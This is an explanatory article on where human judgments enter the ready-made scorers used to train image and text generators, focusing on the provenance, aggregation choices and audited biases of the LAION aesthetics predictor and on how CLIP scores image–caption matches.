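# Whose judgments are inside the ready-made scorers used to train generative models

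## What a scorer is and where human judgment enters it

A scorer is a trained model that takes an image or text and returns a single number meant to represent some quality, such as how beautiful a picture is, how well it fits the request, how toxic a comment is, or how good an answer is overall. Researchers often call a scorer a reward model, and they call its number a reward when they select or train a generator (a model that produces images or text) to make that number as high as possible. Developers often steer a generator with a scorer that someone else built and published.

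A scorer's numbers come from human judgments. People rated photographs or picked the better of two answers, others wrote the instructions for doing so, and a developer fitted a model to the results. Since anyone can download the finished scorer, those judgments can shape generators whose developers never dealt with the people who judged.

### Why developers borrow one

Developers use scorers mainly because having people judge every output would cost too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgments. Using those judgments directly as the reward would have been "prohibitively expensive", because the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. So they paid contractors to compare pairs of short video clips, fitted a model to predict the contractors' choices,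 and used that model to supply the reward. The contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

Training an image generator now requires far more judging than that. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 48 prompts per step, with 24 images for each prompt, and tested versions of it up to step 150. That is 1,152 images a step, or about 173,000 over 150 steps. At four seconds an image, one person would need 192 hours without a break to judge them all, and training would pause for more than an hour at every step to wait for ratings that a scorer can produce almost immediately.

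Downloading a ready-made scorer also saves developers time. Xu, Liu and colleagues spent two months collecting the 136,892 comparisons behind *ImageReward* (2023), their scorer for generated images. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, gives public links to ImageReward, to PickScore (a scorer fitted to web users' choices between generated images) and to the LAION predictor, a small model that estimates on a scale from 1 to 10 how much people would like a picture. Developers use these scorers for years. Ban and colleagues still used the 2023 PickScore as a training reward in October 2026, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) used the 2022 LAION predictor to evaluate its own images.

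### The parts of a scorer

A scorer has five parts that matter here: a pretrained model (the backbone), the items people rated, the people who rated them (the rater pool), the question they answered, and the rule that merged their answers. The scorer's provenance is the documented origin of these parts. Human judgment enters through all five, but in different ways.

The backbone turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the scorer computes its score from that list. For images the backbone is often CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar lists. The caption writers' habits of description therefore affect what the scorer can tell apart, even though nobody asked them to judge anything. The best evidence that a scorer inherits preferences from its backbone comes from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*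 (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two scorers that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma language model and one on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma scorer rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama scorer favored variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues also trained their own scorers under identical settings. More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Gemma and Llama versions close together, and scorers built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

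People also choose which items get rated. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that about 60% of the images used to train the LAION predictor came from one English-language photography contest site. Before anyone voted, the entrants had already decided which of their pictures were worth showing. That collection provides plenty of evidence for scoring photographs, but presumably much less for scoring, say, ceramic bowls.

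Xu and colleagues, for example, recruited ImageReward's raters through a professional annotation company and tested every candidate. They rejected candidates whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other annotators, and 95.8% of the people they kept had at least a college-level education. This is a sensible way to screen out careless workers, but it also screens out people with unusual taste, because the test results don't distinguish between the two.

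Instructions to raters can determine a rating before the raters see the image. The ImageReward instructions state that people eat noodles with utensils, and that an image of someone eating them by hand is "incorrect". A rater who finds that image natural is still supposed to mark it down, so the judgment in the data comes from whoever wrote the instructions.

Human judgment also enters through the rule for merging votes into a single score. Photographs on the contest site drew about 210 votes each. The researchers who first collected them kept the full spread of votes and found that the pictures voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the LAION predictor was trained only on the averages. An average of 5 can mean that everyone gave a picture a middling score, or that half the voters gave it a 1 and the other half a 9.

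### Ratings, comparisons and the usual loss

Rating data give each item a number, while comparison data record choices between items. A scorer fitted to such choices is called a preference model. Some projects collect both kinds of data, as ImageReward did when its annotators rated each image on seven-point scales and then ranked the four to nine images made for the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs, up to 36 for nine images.

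Comparisons are popular partly because people find them easier than giving scores, as Christiano and colleagues saw in some of their tasks. One reason is that two raters who would both pick the left image may disagree about whether it deserves a 6 or an 8. But a choice doesn't record the rater's reason. A rater may pick the more confident of two answers even though it is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. One image may be prettier, cleaner and closer to the prompt than another, and the data don't show which of these qualities decided the choice.

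In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that preference models exploit this and learn to score images by their appearance. They gave scorers one image with two captions and checked whether the correct caption got the higher score. On captions that name the same things in different arrangements, the preference model HPSv3 was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its backbone was right 83.4% of the time before preference training, so that training can also remove a useful ability.

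With ratings, a developer typically fits the scorer so that its output lands close to the average rating. With comparisons, the usual loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is, for each pair,

loss = −log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) )

Here s(preferred) is the score the model currently gives to the item the rater chose, and s(rejected) is its score for the other item. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference t into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the predicted probability that a rater makes this choice. The natural logarithm and the minus sign make the loss smaller as this probability rises.

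If the two items have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred item leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, and training will push the two scores towards the rater's order. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

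The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, so a preference model's raw score has no natural zero, and a score of 3 does not mean "good". Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns against treating the score as an absolute measure of value. It also says that the Bradley–Terry model does not commit anyone to the view that human values fit on one scale, and that the model is attractive because it gives a simple loss. That seems right as a description of the mathematics, but a developer who trains a generator on the score is acting as if one scale were enough.

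### What merging does to disagreement

In a simple example, two groups of raters score two images. The first group gives image A an 8 and image B a 6, while the second gives A a 3 and B a 6. All the raters are careful and their scores stay fixed, so only the number of raters from each group varies.

| Share of raters from group one | Average for A | Average for B | Higher average | Share choosing A over B |
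|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 | 6 | A | 90% |
| 55% | 5.75 | 6 | B | 55% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 6 | B | 50% |

A wins by 7.5 to 6 when 90% of the raters come from group one, but B wins by 6 to 5.5 when the groups are equal in size. A developer could honestly report either result as what people prefer.

In the middle row, where 55% of the raters come from group one, averaging the ratings puts B ahead because group two dislikes A more strongly than group one likes it. Comparison data from the same people put A ahead, because 55% of them would choose it and a choice does not record strength of preference. A wins under averaging only if more than 60% of the raters come from group one, and under comparisons only if more than half do. A developer who picks a data format, even for convenience, is therefore also deciding whose view prevails.

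In every row, the scorer learns which option wins but not that the raters disagreed. An image that all raters put at 7.5 would get the same score as image A in the first row, so the score doesn't show that group two gave image A a 3. With comparison data, the size of the gap between scores does partly reflect the split. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. For one pair of answers with that split, the loss is smallest when the direct answer scores about 0.41 higher. But the same gap would result if every annotator were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards directness. And a developer who always keeps the top-scoring answer will give every user the direct one.

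*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the loss above ranks many items by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the item to a randomly chosen alternative. Under this rule, items that nearly everyone finds acceptable do better than items that some people love and others hate, which is why critics say it rewards blandness. Real scorers are trained on only a sparse set of comparisons and have to generalize from them, so the result holds for them only loosely. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scorer, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

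A fair defence of all this is that much disagreement is just error. Christiano and colleagues' method assumed a 10% chance that a contractor had answered at random. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which is critical of majority labels for hate speech, concedes that when three annotators split two to one, the odd one out may have misread the post. If so, outvoting them is correct. But error seems unlikely to explain most cases. On a sample of 778 image pairs, where random answers would agree half the time, the trained and screened ImageReward annotators agreed with one another only about 65% of the time, and the researchers who had devised the task agreed among themselves about 71% of the time.

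### What developers do with the score

A score can change what a generator produces in four ways.

- **Filtering training data:** the developer scores a large collection and discards everything below a cut-off, as the non-profit LAION did for the pictures on which Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion.
- **Best-of-n:** the developer generates n outputs for the same request and keeps the one with the highest score.
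- **Noise optimization:** an image generator starts from a random pattern, and the developer changes that pattern step by step to raise the score while leaving the generator itself alone.
- **Training the generator's weights:** the developer adjusts the generator's internal parameters so that its outputs score higher on average, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

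All four can pass on a skew, which is a systematic difference in scores between groups, styles, dialects or cultures that is not explained by the quality the scorer is meant to measure. Strong optimization can enlarge a small skew.

### Three questions to ask of any scorer

There are three questions to ask about a scorer: who made the judgments behind it, what it favours, and whether the first explains the second. Documents, where they exist, answer the first. To answer the second, an auditor runs the scorer on chosen items and compares the scores, which requires no knowledge of the raters.

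It is hard to show that a scorer's preferences came from its raters, and a resemblance between the two is weak evidence. Taylor and colleagues found that the LAION predictor gives high scores to realistic landscapes and portraits, and that many of its ratings came from photographers. The photographers' tastes may well explain the scores, but CLIP or the choice of images could produce the same pattern. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) name the prompts, the generators that made the rated images, the raters' preferences and the design of the model as possible sources of bias in image scorers. A convincing test changes one part and holds the others fixed, as Christian and colleagues did for the backbone. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes close to doing this for raters. Its language models ranked differently depending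 on how the developers selected or weighted the people whose preferences they used.

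## The LAION aesthetics predictor: photographers, Discord users and eighteen volunteers

LAION is a German non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded in 2021 to make datasets and models freely available. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images, with their captions. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation for the research project Knowing Machines, Buschek and Thorp calculated that one person spending a second on each image would need 781 years of full-time work. Schuhmann wanted the attractive images, so he built a scorer to find them.

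Most of this scorer's provenance is public, though some of it is hard to find. Taylor and colleagues pieced it together from a blog post, several code and data repositories, and an unlisted YouTube video they found while searching LAION's public chat server.

### From 5,000 ratings to three datasets

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes two versions. He fitted the first to only 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. It was a linear model, which multiplies each number that CLIP produces for an image by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

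score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The values e₁ to e₇₆₈ are CLIP's description of the image, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. Schuhmann used this model to select collections of 8 million and 120 million high-scoring images, found the results encouraging, and gathered more ratings.

The second version, from August 2022, is the one that developers still download. Schuhmann trained several networks on three datasets: photographs from a contest website, a much larger batch of AI-generated images, and logos. Some of the networks had non-linear steps, which let a network weigh a feature differently depending on what else is in the picture. Blur could then count in favour of a portrait and against a street scene. Some of these networks predicted the ratings slightly better than the linear model did. Schuhmann chose the linear model anyway because "in our subjective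 view" it gave the best-looking results when he used it to rank the images in LAION-5B. (The released file stacks several linear layers, but a stack of linear steps still amounts to one weighted sum.)

Choosing by eye made some sense, because the networks' errors were measured on images that people had rated, while Schuhmann wanted to sort web images, for which he had no ratings. A model can easily improve on rated images while getting worse at sorting web images. But his own taste was then the only check on how well the model sorted web images. Others would also struggle to repeat the work. In the video, he asked for volunteers to reproduce the preparation of the training data because he could no longer find his code.

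Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. That seems too strong for the evidence, since he was choosing between models with similar errors, all of which he had fitted to other people's ratings. He probably influenced the predictor more by choosing the datasets.

### Whose ratings count most

The contest photographs come from Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), a dataset that Murray and other computer vision researchers scraped from dpchallenge.com in 2012. Members of that site enter photographs in themed contests and rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. Neither the photographers nor the voters had agreed to this use.

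The AI-generated images come from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, released in July 2022. He ran a bot on the chat platform Discord, where users typed prompts, received pictures and rated them from 1 to 10. According to Biderman in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, the users produced over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, gave more than 176,000 ratings and released everything into the public domain. Unlike the photographers, they were rating images for the purpose JD-P describes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, which was to train models that guide AI-generated images towards what people prefer.

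Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the logos in LAION-Logos, a set taken from LAION-5B. Schuhmann added the set so that the predictor would get better at judging images with text.

The table uses Taylor and colleagues' counts. The totals in the fourth column come from multiplying the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Images with ratings | Average ratings per image | Total ratings | Share of training images |
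|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | 53.7 million | 60% |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 176,000 | 34% |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 40,000 | 6% |

The photographers cast more than 99% of the ratings, but their share of the influence on the predictor is far smaller. The predictor learns one average rating for each photograph, so their 53.7 million votes become 255,530 training targets. When only one Discord user has rated an image, that rating affects the predictor about as much as the combined ratings of 210 photographers.

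Influence among the Discord users is uneven too. Taylor and colleagues count 294 of them, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, or about 3,000 each. If their share of the rated images was the same, these 50 people supplied close to 30% of the predictor's training data. Pressman warned about the Discord users in the dataset's documentation. He had not surveyed them, but he assumed most lived in the United States and Europe and expected their taste to lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

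Figures from Taylor and colleagues indicate that most images in the two smaller datasets had only one rater, though different images had different raters. They write that a single person chose a majority of the ratings in both datasets, but nothing in the counts suggests that one individual rated most of either.

The reported sizes of LAION-Logos also differ. Schuhmann gives 15,000 images, while Taylor and colleagues count 26,730. The dataset may have grown after he wrote, or he may have used only part of it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the predictor, because logos are between 4% and 6% of the training images either way.

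Less is known about the dpchallenge voters. Taylor and colleagues infer that they were mostly western, based on the site's language and who had internet access at the time. Buschek and Thorp looked at the site's leaderboard of reviewers. The top 50 had written or cast more than 7.5 million reviews, and 95% of the 41 who gave a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp describe the top reviewers as mostly middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities.

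The leaderboard is good evidence about the site's regulars, but it doesn't record who voted on the photographs in AVA. Even if all 7.5 million reviews were AVA votes, they would make up only about 14% of AVA's total. Each voter also has little effect on a photograph's score. When a photograph has 210 votes, one voter who switches from a 1 to a 10 raises its average by 0.04. This counts against Buschek and Thorp's suggestion that individuals on the site, such as a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin, have an outsized influence on image generators, though their concern applies much better to the Discord users.

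### Different questions on one scale

The Discord users and the logo volunteers rated how much they liked an image, which is roughly what the predictor's score is meant to represent. The photographers on dpchallenge instead judged each photograph as an entry on a theme, such as skyscapes.

Suppose entries in a contest about fear average 5.0 and entries in a contest about skies average 5.8. A score of 5.5 would be above average in the first and below average in the second. The predictor receives the 5.5 in both cases, but not the theme. It also can't distinguish a dull photograph from a beautiful one that voters marked down for not fitting the theme.

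This probably biases the scores against unpleasant subjects. Murray and colleagues found that photographs in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tend to get lower votes. A predictor trained on those votes can learn to give a frightening picture a low score, even if the voters thought it was a very good picture of something frightening. Murray and colleagues had criticized earlier datasets for separating scores from the setting in which people gave them. They recorded each photograph's contest in AVA, but Schuhmann's training data left the contests out.

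### What gets a high score

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections. They mostly compared images above and below a score of 6.5, which researchers often treat as the mark of high quality. Only 625,000 of the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B reach that score, or about one in 3,800.

The first collection was the 1.2 billion of these images that score at least 4.5. Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that name groups of people, and for each word they calculated its pointwise mutual information with the high-scoring subset:

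PMI = log( share of captions above 6.5 with the word / share of all captions with the word )

A positive value means the word appears in captions of high-scoring images more often than chance would predict. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 of these captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than chance would predict. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

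Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass than those that mention Jews or Muslims. Captions that mention Asian or African people were more likely to pass than those that mention European, Caucasian or Latin American people, a pattern that a simple preference for the West is unlikely to produce. Taylor and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that people seldom mention in a caption that someone is white.

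Caption counts are an imprecise way to measure this. "White" and the words for Latin American people both had a PMI of −0.95, meaning they appeared 39% as often as chance would predict if the logarithm is natural, or 52% if it is base 2. But "white" appeared in 9,617 high-scoring captions and the Latin American terms in 26. Many of the 9,617 presumably describe objects, such as dresses and walls, rather than people.

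The result for women is based on far more captions, but it also has more than one explanation. The predictor may score a picture higher because it shows a woman, or the kinds of picture that score well, such as carefully lit portraits, may show women more often. The images' sources make the second explanation plausible. Online shops, stock photo agencies and general web hosts dominate the full set of 1.2 billion images. Among images scoring above 6.5, more come from sites where photographers and independent artists show their work, such as 500px, SmugMug and DeviantArt, and 25 domains supply about 52% of these images. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have to change the person in a picture and keep everything else the same.

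The second collection contained 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table covers 11 of the museum's 19 departments, and the percentages come from Taylor and colleagues' counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | Share at 6 or more | Number at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
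| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.11% | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0.01% | 0 |
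| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |

The 177 images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The 19th-century Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the images, and no other artist made more than six.

The third collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 images of mostly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of it but 73% of the images that score at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings score that high. Realist, Romantic and Impressionist works have median scores near 5.9, compared with 5.5 for Cubism and 5.05 for Pop Art.

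Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, both painters of French city streets, did best in the results that Taylor and colleagues print. Of Cortès's 214 pictures, 208 passed, as did 168 of Blanchard's 170. One of Picasso's 762 passed, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's did.

Cortès and Blanchard, two very similar painters, may also explain why cityscapes appear to score so well. If WikiArt files all their pictures under cityscapes, they painted 376 of the 539 cityscapes that score above 6.5. Without them, the pass rate for cityscapes drops from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

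### Western taste or flat pictures

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as showing an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores art by white western taste. Their main evidence is that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or West Asian work in the museum scored 6.5 or higher.

But no Greek, Roman or medieval work scored above 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. At the easier cut-off of 6, Islamic art passed more often than European sculpture. Greek and Roman art, arguably the core of the western canon, had the lowest median of all 19 departments. A third of the images above 6.5 are Japanese prints. Taylor and colleagues respond that western artists have long been fascinated by eastern art. That might explain the prints' high scores, but it doesn't explain the low scores of Greek and Roman art.

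A simpler account is that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, colourful pictures of recognizable scenes. Taylor and colleagues mention flatness as a partial explanation. The museum's image of a bronze helmet is a catalogue photograph of a single object, and a scorer trained largely on photography contests may well give it a low score because it is a dull photograph. Flatness alone doesn't explain the results, since only 13 of 60,889 drawings and prints passed. Many of the museum's drawings and prints are monochrome, and many are sketches or designs rather than finished scenes.

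Some evidence of a cultural skew remains. Every image that scored above 6.5 was by a western or Japanese artist, although the Asian Art department also holds Chinese, Korean and Indian paintings, which are as flat as Hokusai's prints. A fair test would compare, for instance, Persian and Indian miniatures with European paintings of similar size, colour and subject, which the department totals don't allow. Even if a filter removes Islamic art because most of it consists of objects, the art is still excluded, so the cause matters more for fixing the predictor than for judging its effects.

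Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. The failure of abstract art fits this, but the museum's paintings outscored its photographs, and Impressionism did as well as Realism. Their other suggestion is that the predictor reflects a "male gaze" that treats women as something for men to look at. The caption result supports this, but only three of the 1,923 nudes in WikiArt passed, which counts against it.

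### From filter to reward

The first large use of the predictor was to filter training data. Schuhmann gave LAION's selections to the team that built Stable Diffusion, and they trained version 1 on the 600 million images with scores of at least 5. That is about a quarter of the English-captioned images in LAION-5B, so this filter was far looser than the 6.5 cut-off in most of the audit. It would still have removed most of the museum. In 15 of the 19 departments the median is below 5, which means that more than half the images would fail. (Buschek and Thorp report that the company Midjourney used the same 600 million images, which they call the smallest of LAION's selections. Schuhmann lists three smaller ones and names only the Stable Diffusion team.)

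Some of the pictures that the Discord users rated came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. The predictor was trained on their ratings and then used to select the training images for Stable Diffusion version 1.

In 2023 researchers began to use the predictor as a reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO for training image generators on any score. Such a generator starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. DDPO treats each step as a decision, scores the finished picture, and changes the generator in this direction:

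gradient = average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Here c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished picture and r is its reward. The term p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) is the probability that the generator takes a particular step from one noisy picture to the next, and ∇ gives the change in the generator's weights that would make this step more likely. Multiplying this change by the reward increases the probability most for the steps that led to high-scoring pictures. The method needs only the score, so a developer can use a scorer without knowing how it works.

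Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts drawn from a list of 45 common animals, with the LAION predictor as the reward. During training, the model's pictures of animals changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The same change appeared in its pictures of animals and everyday objects that were not in the training prompts.

This seems to contradict the idea that the predictor measures photorealism. A possible reason is that an average of 210 votes seldom gets near 10, because some voters always disagree, while a single Discord user's 10 goes straight into training. The highest targets may therefore come mainly from AI-generated art and logos, even though most of the training images are photographs. Black and colleagues do remark that the highest-rated images mostly contain artwork. If this is right, the photographers' ratings shape the scores of ordinary pictures,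 and the Discord users' ratings determine what a generator produces when it is trained to maximize the score. Retraining the predictor without each dataset in turn would test this.

The drift from photographs towards drawings is weaker evidence about the predictor's taste than it first appears, because it may have another cause. Black and colleagues also used a different scorer to reward the generator for matching prompts such as an animal riding a bike, and nearly all of those pictures became more cartoon-like too. The researchers suggest that the generator may have learned such scenes mostly from illustrations, or that this other scorer may recognize simple cartoons more easily. The reward still clearly matters, because training for small file sizes produced smooth pictures without backgrounds instead.

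Information about the raters was already getting lost at this stage. Black and colleagues attribute the predictor to 176,000 human ratings, a figure that covers only the Discord dataset and leaves out the photographers. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which also used the predictor as a reward, attributes it to "a variety of human-labeled sources". The original filename, "sac+logos+ava1-l14-linearMSE.pth", lists the three datasets, but a contributor renamed the file "aesthetic-model.pth" in TRL's *ddpo-aesthetic-predictor*, a copy for developers who want to use DDPO.

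### Use in 2026 and possible successors

Developers still use the predictor to filter training images. For *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open dataset of 103.8 million images for training generators. They dropped every image that scored below 5 from its two largest sources, LAION-5B's English-captioned images and a similar web collection called COYO. Stable Diffusion's builders had used the same cut-off four years earlier. This filter and a minimum resolution reduced about 2.8 billion images to 91 million. The two sources supply 62% of the finished dataset, and Aubin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generator solely on this dataset. They also used aesthetic scores to help decide which of two near-identical images to keep.

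Data-preparation software makes the predictor easy to adopt without much thought. It is the default model in Ververica's *pyflink.multimodal.operators.image_aesthetic_score*, a function for scoring large batches of images. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.aesthetics* loads the same weights to score video, although none of the raters judged video.

It remains in use as a reward as well. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) presents a method for training a language model to rewrite people's prompts so that an image generator gives better results. An image earns nothing unless its CLIP similarity to the original prompt passes a threshold. If it passes, the aesthetic part of the reward is a multiplier:

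R = exp(Δa)

Δa is the improvement in the LAION predictor's score. A half-point gain multiplies the reward by 1.65, and a one-point gain multiplies it by 2.72. A person who asks for a plain picture of a kitchen may therefore get a rewritten prompt that moves the picture towards whatever the predictor scores highly, as long as CLIP still scores the result as enough like a kitchen.

Other researchers use the predictor only to test their results. In *V-GRPO*, Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five other rewards, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, and the average LAION score rose from 5.13 to 6.02. The pictures may have improved, but PickScore and HPSv2.1 are, like the LAION predictor, CLIP-based models fitted to people's preferences, so all three could give high scores to some of the same features. Agreement between such scorers is weaker evidence of better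 pictures than new human judgments would be.

Schuhmann had invited others to improve on the predictor, but Taylor and colleagues found that LAION had released no new aesthetic scorer by January 2026. LAION had started work on one. In *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) announced a version with a larger CLIP backbone, trained on the same three datasets and therefore on the same raters' judgments. They also planned to collect millions of new ratings through the Stable Horde, a volunteer network that generates images for free. People who rated images would move up the queue to have their own generated.

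About two weeks after the launch, dbzer0's *The AI Horde Aesthetic and Artifacts Rating now on HuggingFace* reported 175,060 ratings from a single app, nearly as many as in the whole Simulacra dataset. The network's users have since published the data, and the developer of *aesthetics scorer* trained an independent model on ratings from the same community. These raters, like the earlier ones, generate AI images as a hobby, so the new data add many ratings but little variety in who is rating.

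*Aesthetic Predictor V2.5* (discus0434, 2024) is the closest thing to a successor, though it has no official connection to LAION. It replaces CLIP with a newer backbone called SigLIP and keeps the scale from 1 to 10. Its developer presents it as an improvement on version 2 that handles a wider range of images. Both changes could affect which pictures score well, so the results of Taylor and colleagues' audit may not apply to it.

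Pan (2026), in *SILVA*, trained a scorer for illustrations on rankings by an OpenAI model instead of human ratings. The OpenAI model ranked eight pictures at a time. On illustrations held back from training, the rank correlation between SILVA's scores and those rankings was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This measures how well SILVA copies the OpenAI model's preferences, but gives little evidence about whether people share them.

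## CLIP scores: judgments nobody was asked to make

LAION had already filtered the LAION-5B images that Schuhmann's predictor scored with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It used CLIP to score how well each web image matched its caption, and dropped the pairs that scored too low. CLIP is also the backbone of the predictor itself and of several preference models. CLIP learned from captions that people had written for their own purposes, not from image ratings, so its provenance depends on who wrote those captions and how OpenAI chose among them.

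### How CLIP scores a match

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. The model has to match each image to its own caption among all those in the batch, and each caption to its own image. Training turns the two vectors of a true pair towards each other and the vectors of all other pairings apart. A caption that came with a different image counts as wrong, even if it would suit this one too.

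The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between its vectors:

cos(v, c) = (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + …) / (|v| × |c|)

Here v is the image's vector, c is the caption's, and |v| and |c| are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP's vectors have 512 numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4) and its caption has (−3, 4). Both have length 5, so

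cos = (3 × (−3) + 4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 7/25 = 0.28

An unrelated caption at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A vector's length doesn't affect the score, so doubling the first caption's vector to (−6, 8) leaves its score at 0.28.

A cosine of 0.28 means an angle of about 74 degrees, which sounds like a poor match. But cosines from CLIP rarely get much higher. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, generally saw values between 0 and 0.4. The way CLIP learns helps to explain this. During training, the model converts cosines into the probability that a caption belongs to an image:

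p = exp(cos(v, c)/τ) / (sum of exp(cos/τ) over all captions in the batch)

The number τ, called the temperature, starts at 0.07. If the only other caption scores 0, the caption at 0.28 gets a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%. With 32,767 other captions at 0, it would get only 0.2%, but training can lower τ to 0.01, which raises the probability to almost 100%. A small gap between cosines is therefore enough to give one caption nearly all the probability. As with a preference model's scores, only the differences affect the probabilities, so a developer who wants a cut-off has to find one by other means.

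Hessel and colleagues turned the cosine into a metric, also called CLIPScore, for grading captions written by machines:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

The multiplication stretches the usual values to a range of roughly 0 to 1, so the pair above gets 0.7. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with a standard set of expert caption ratings. The best earlier method reached 0.50, but it needed several human captions of each picture for comparison, while CLIPScore needed none. Researchers soon used the same formula to grade generated images instead of captions, with the prompt as the fixed caption.

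### Who wrote the captions

OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs on which it trained CLIP. Radford and colleagues say only that the pairs came from a variety of public sources on the internet, but they do explain how they selected them. They drew up 500,000 search terms and collected up to 20,000 pairs whose text contained each term. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added pairs of words that tend to occur together, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and entries from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. (Hessel and colleagues write that OpenAI ran the terms through a search engine, which Radford and colleagues don't mention.)

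The editors of the English Wikipedia therefore unknowingly had some influence on CLIP's training data. A festival they never wrote about was unlikely to become a search term. The limit of 20,000 pairs per term kept very common subjects from dominating the data, but if each pair counts towards one term, at most 4% of the terms can have reached it. For the rest, the amount of training data depended on how many captions people had put online.

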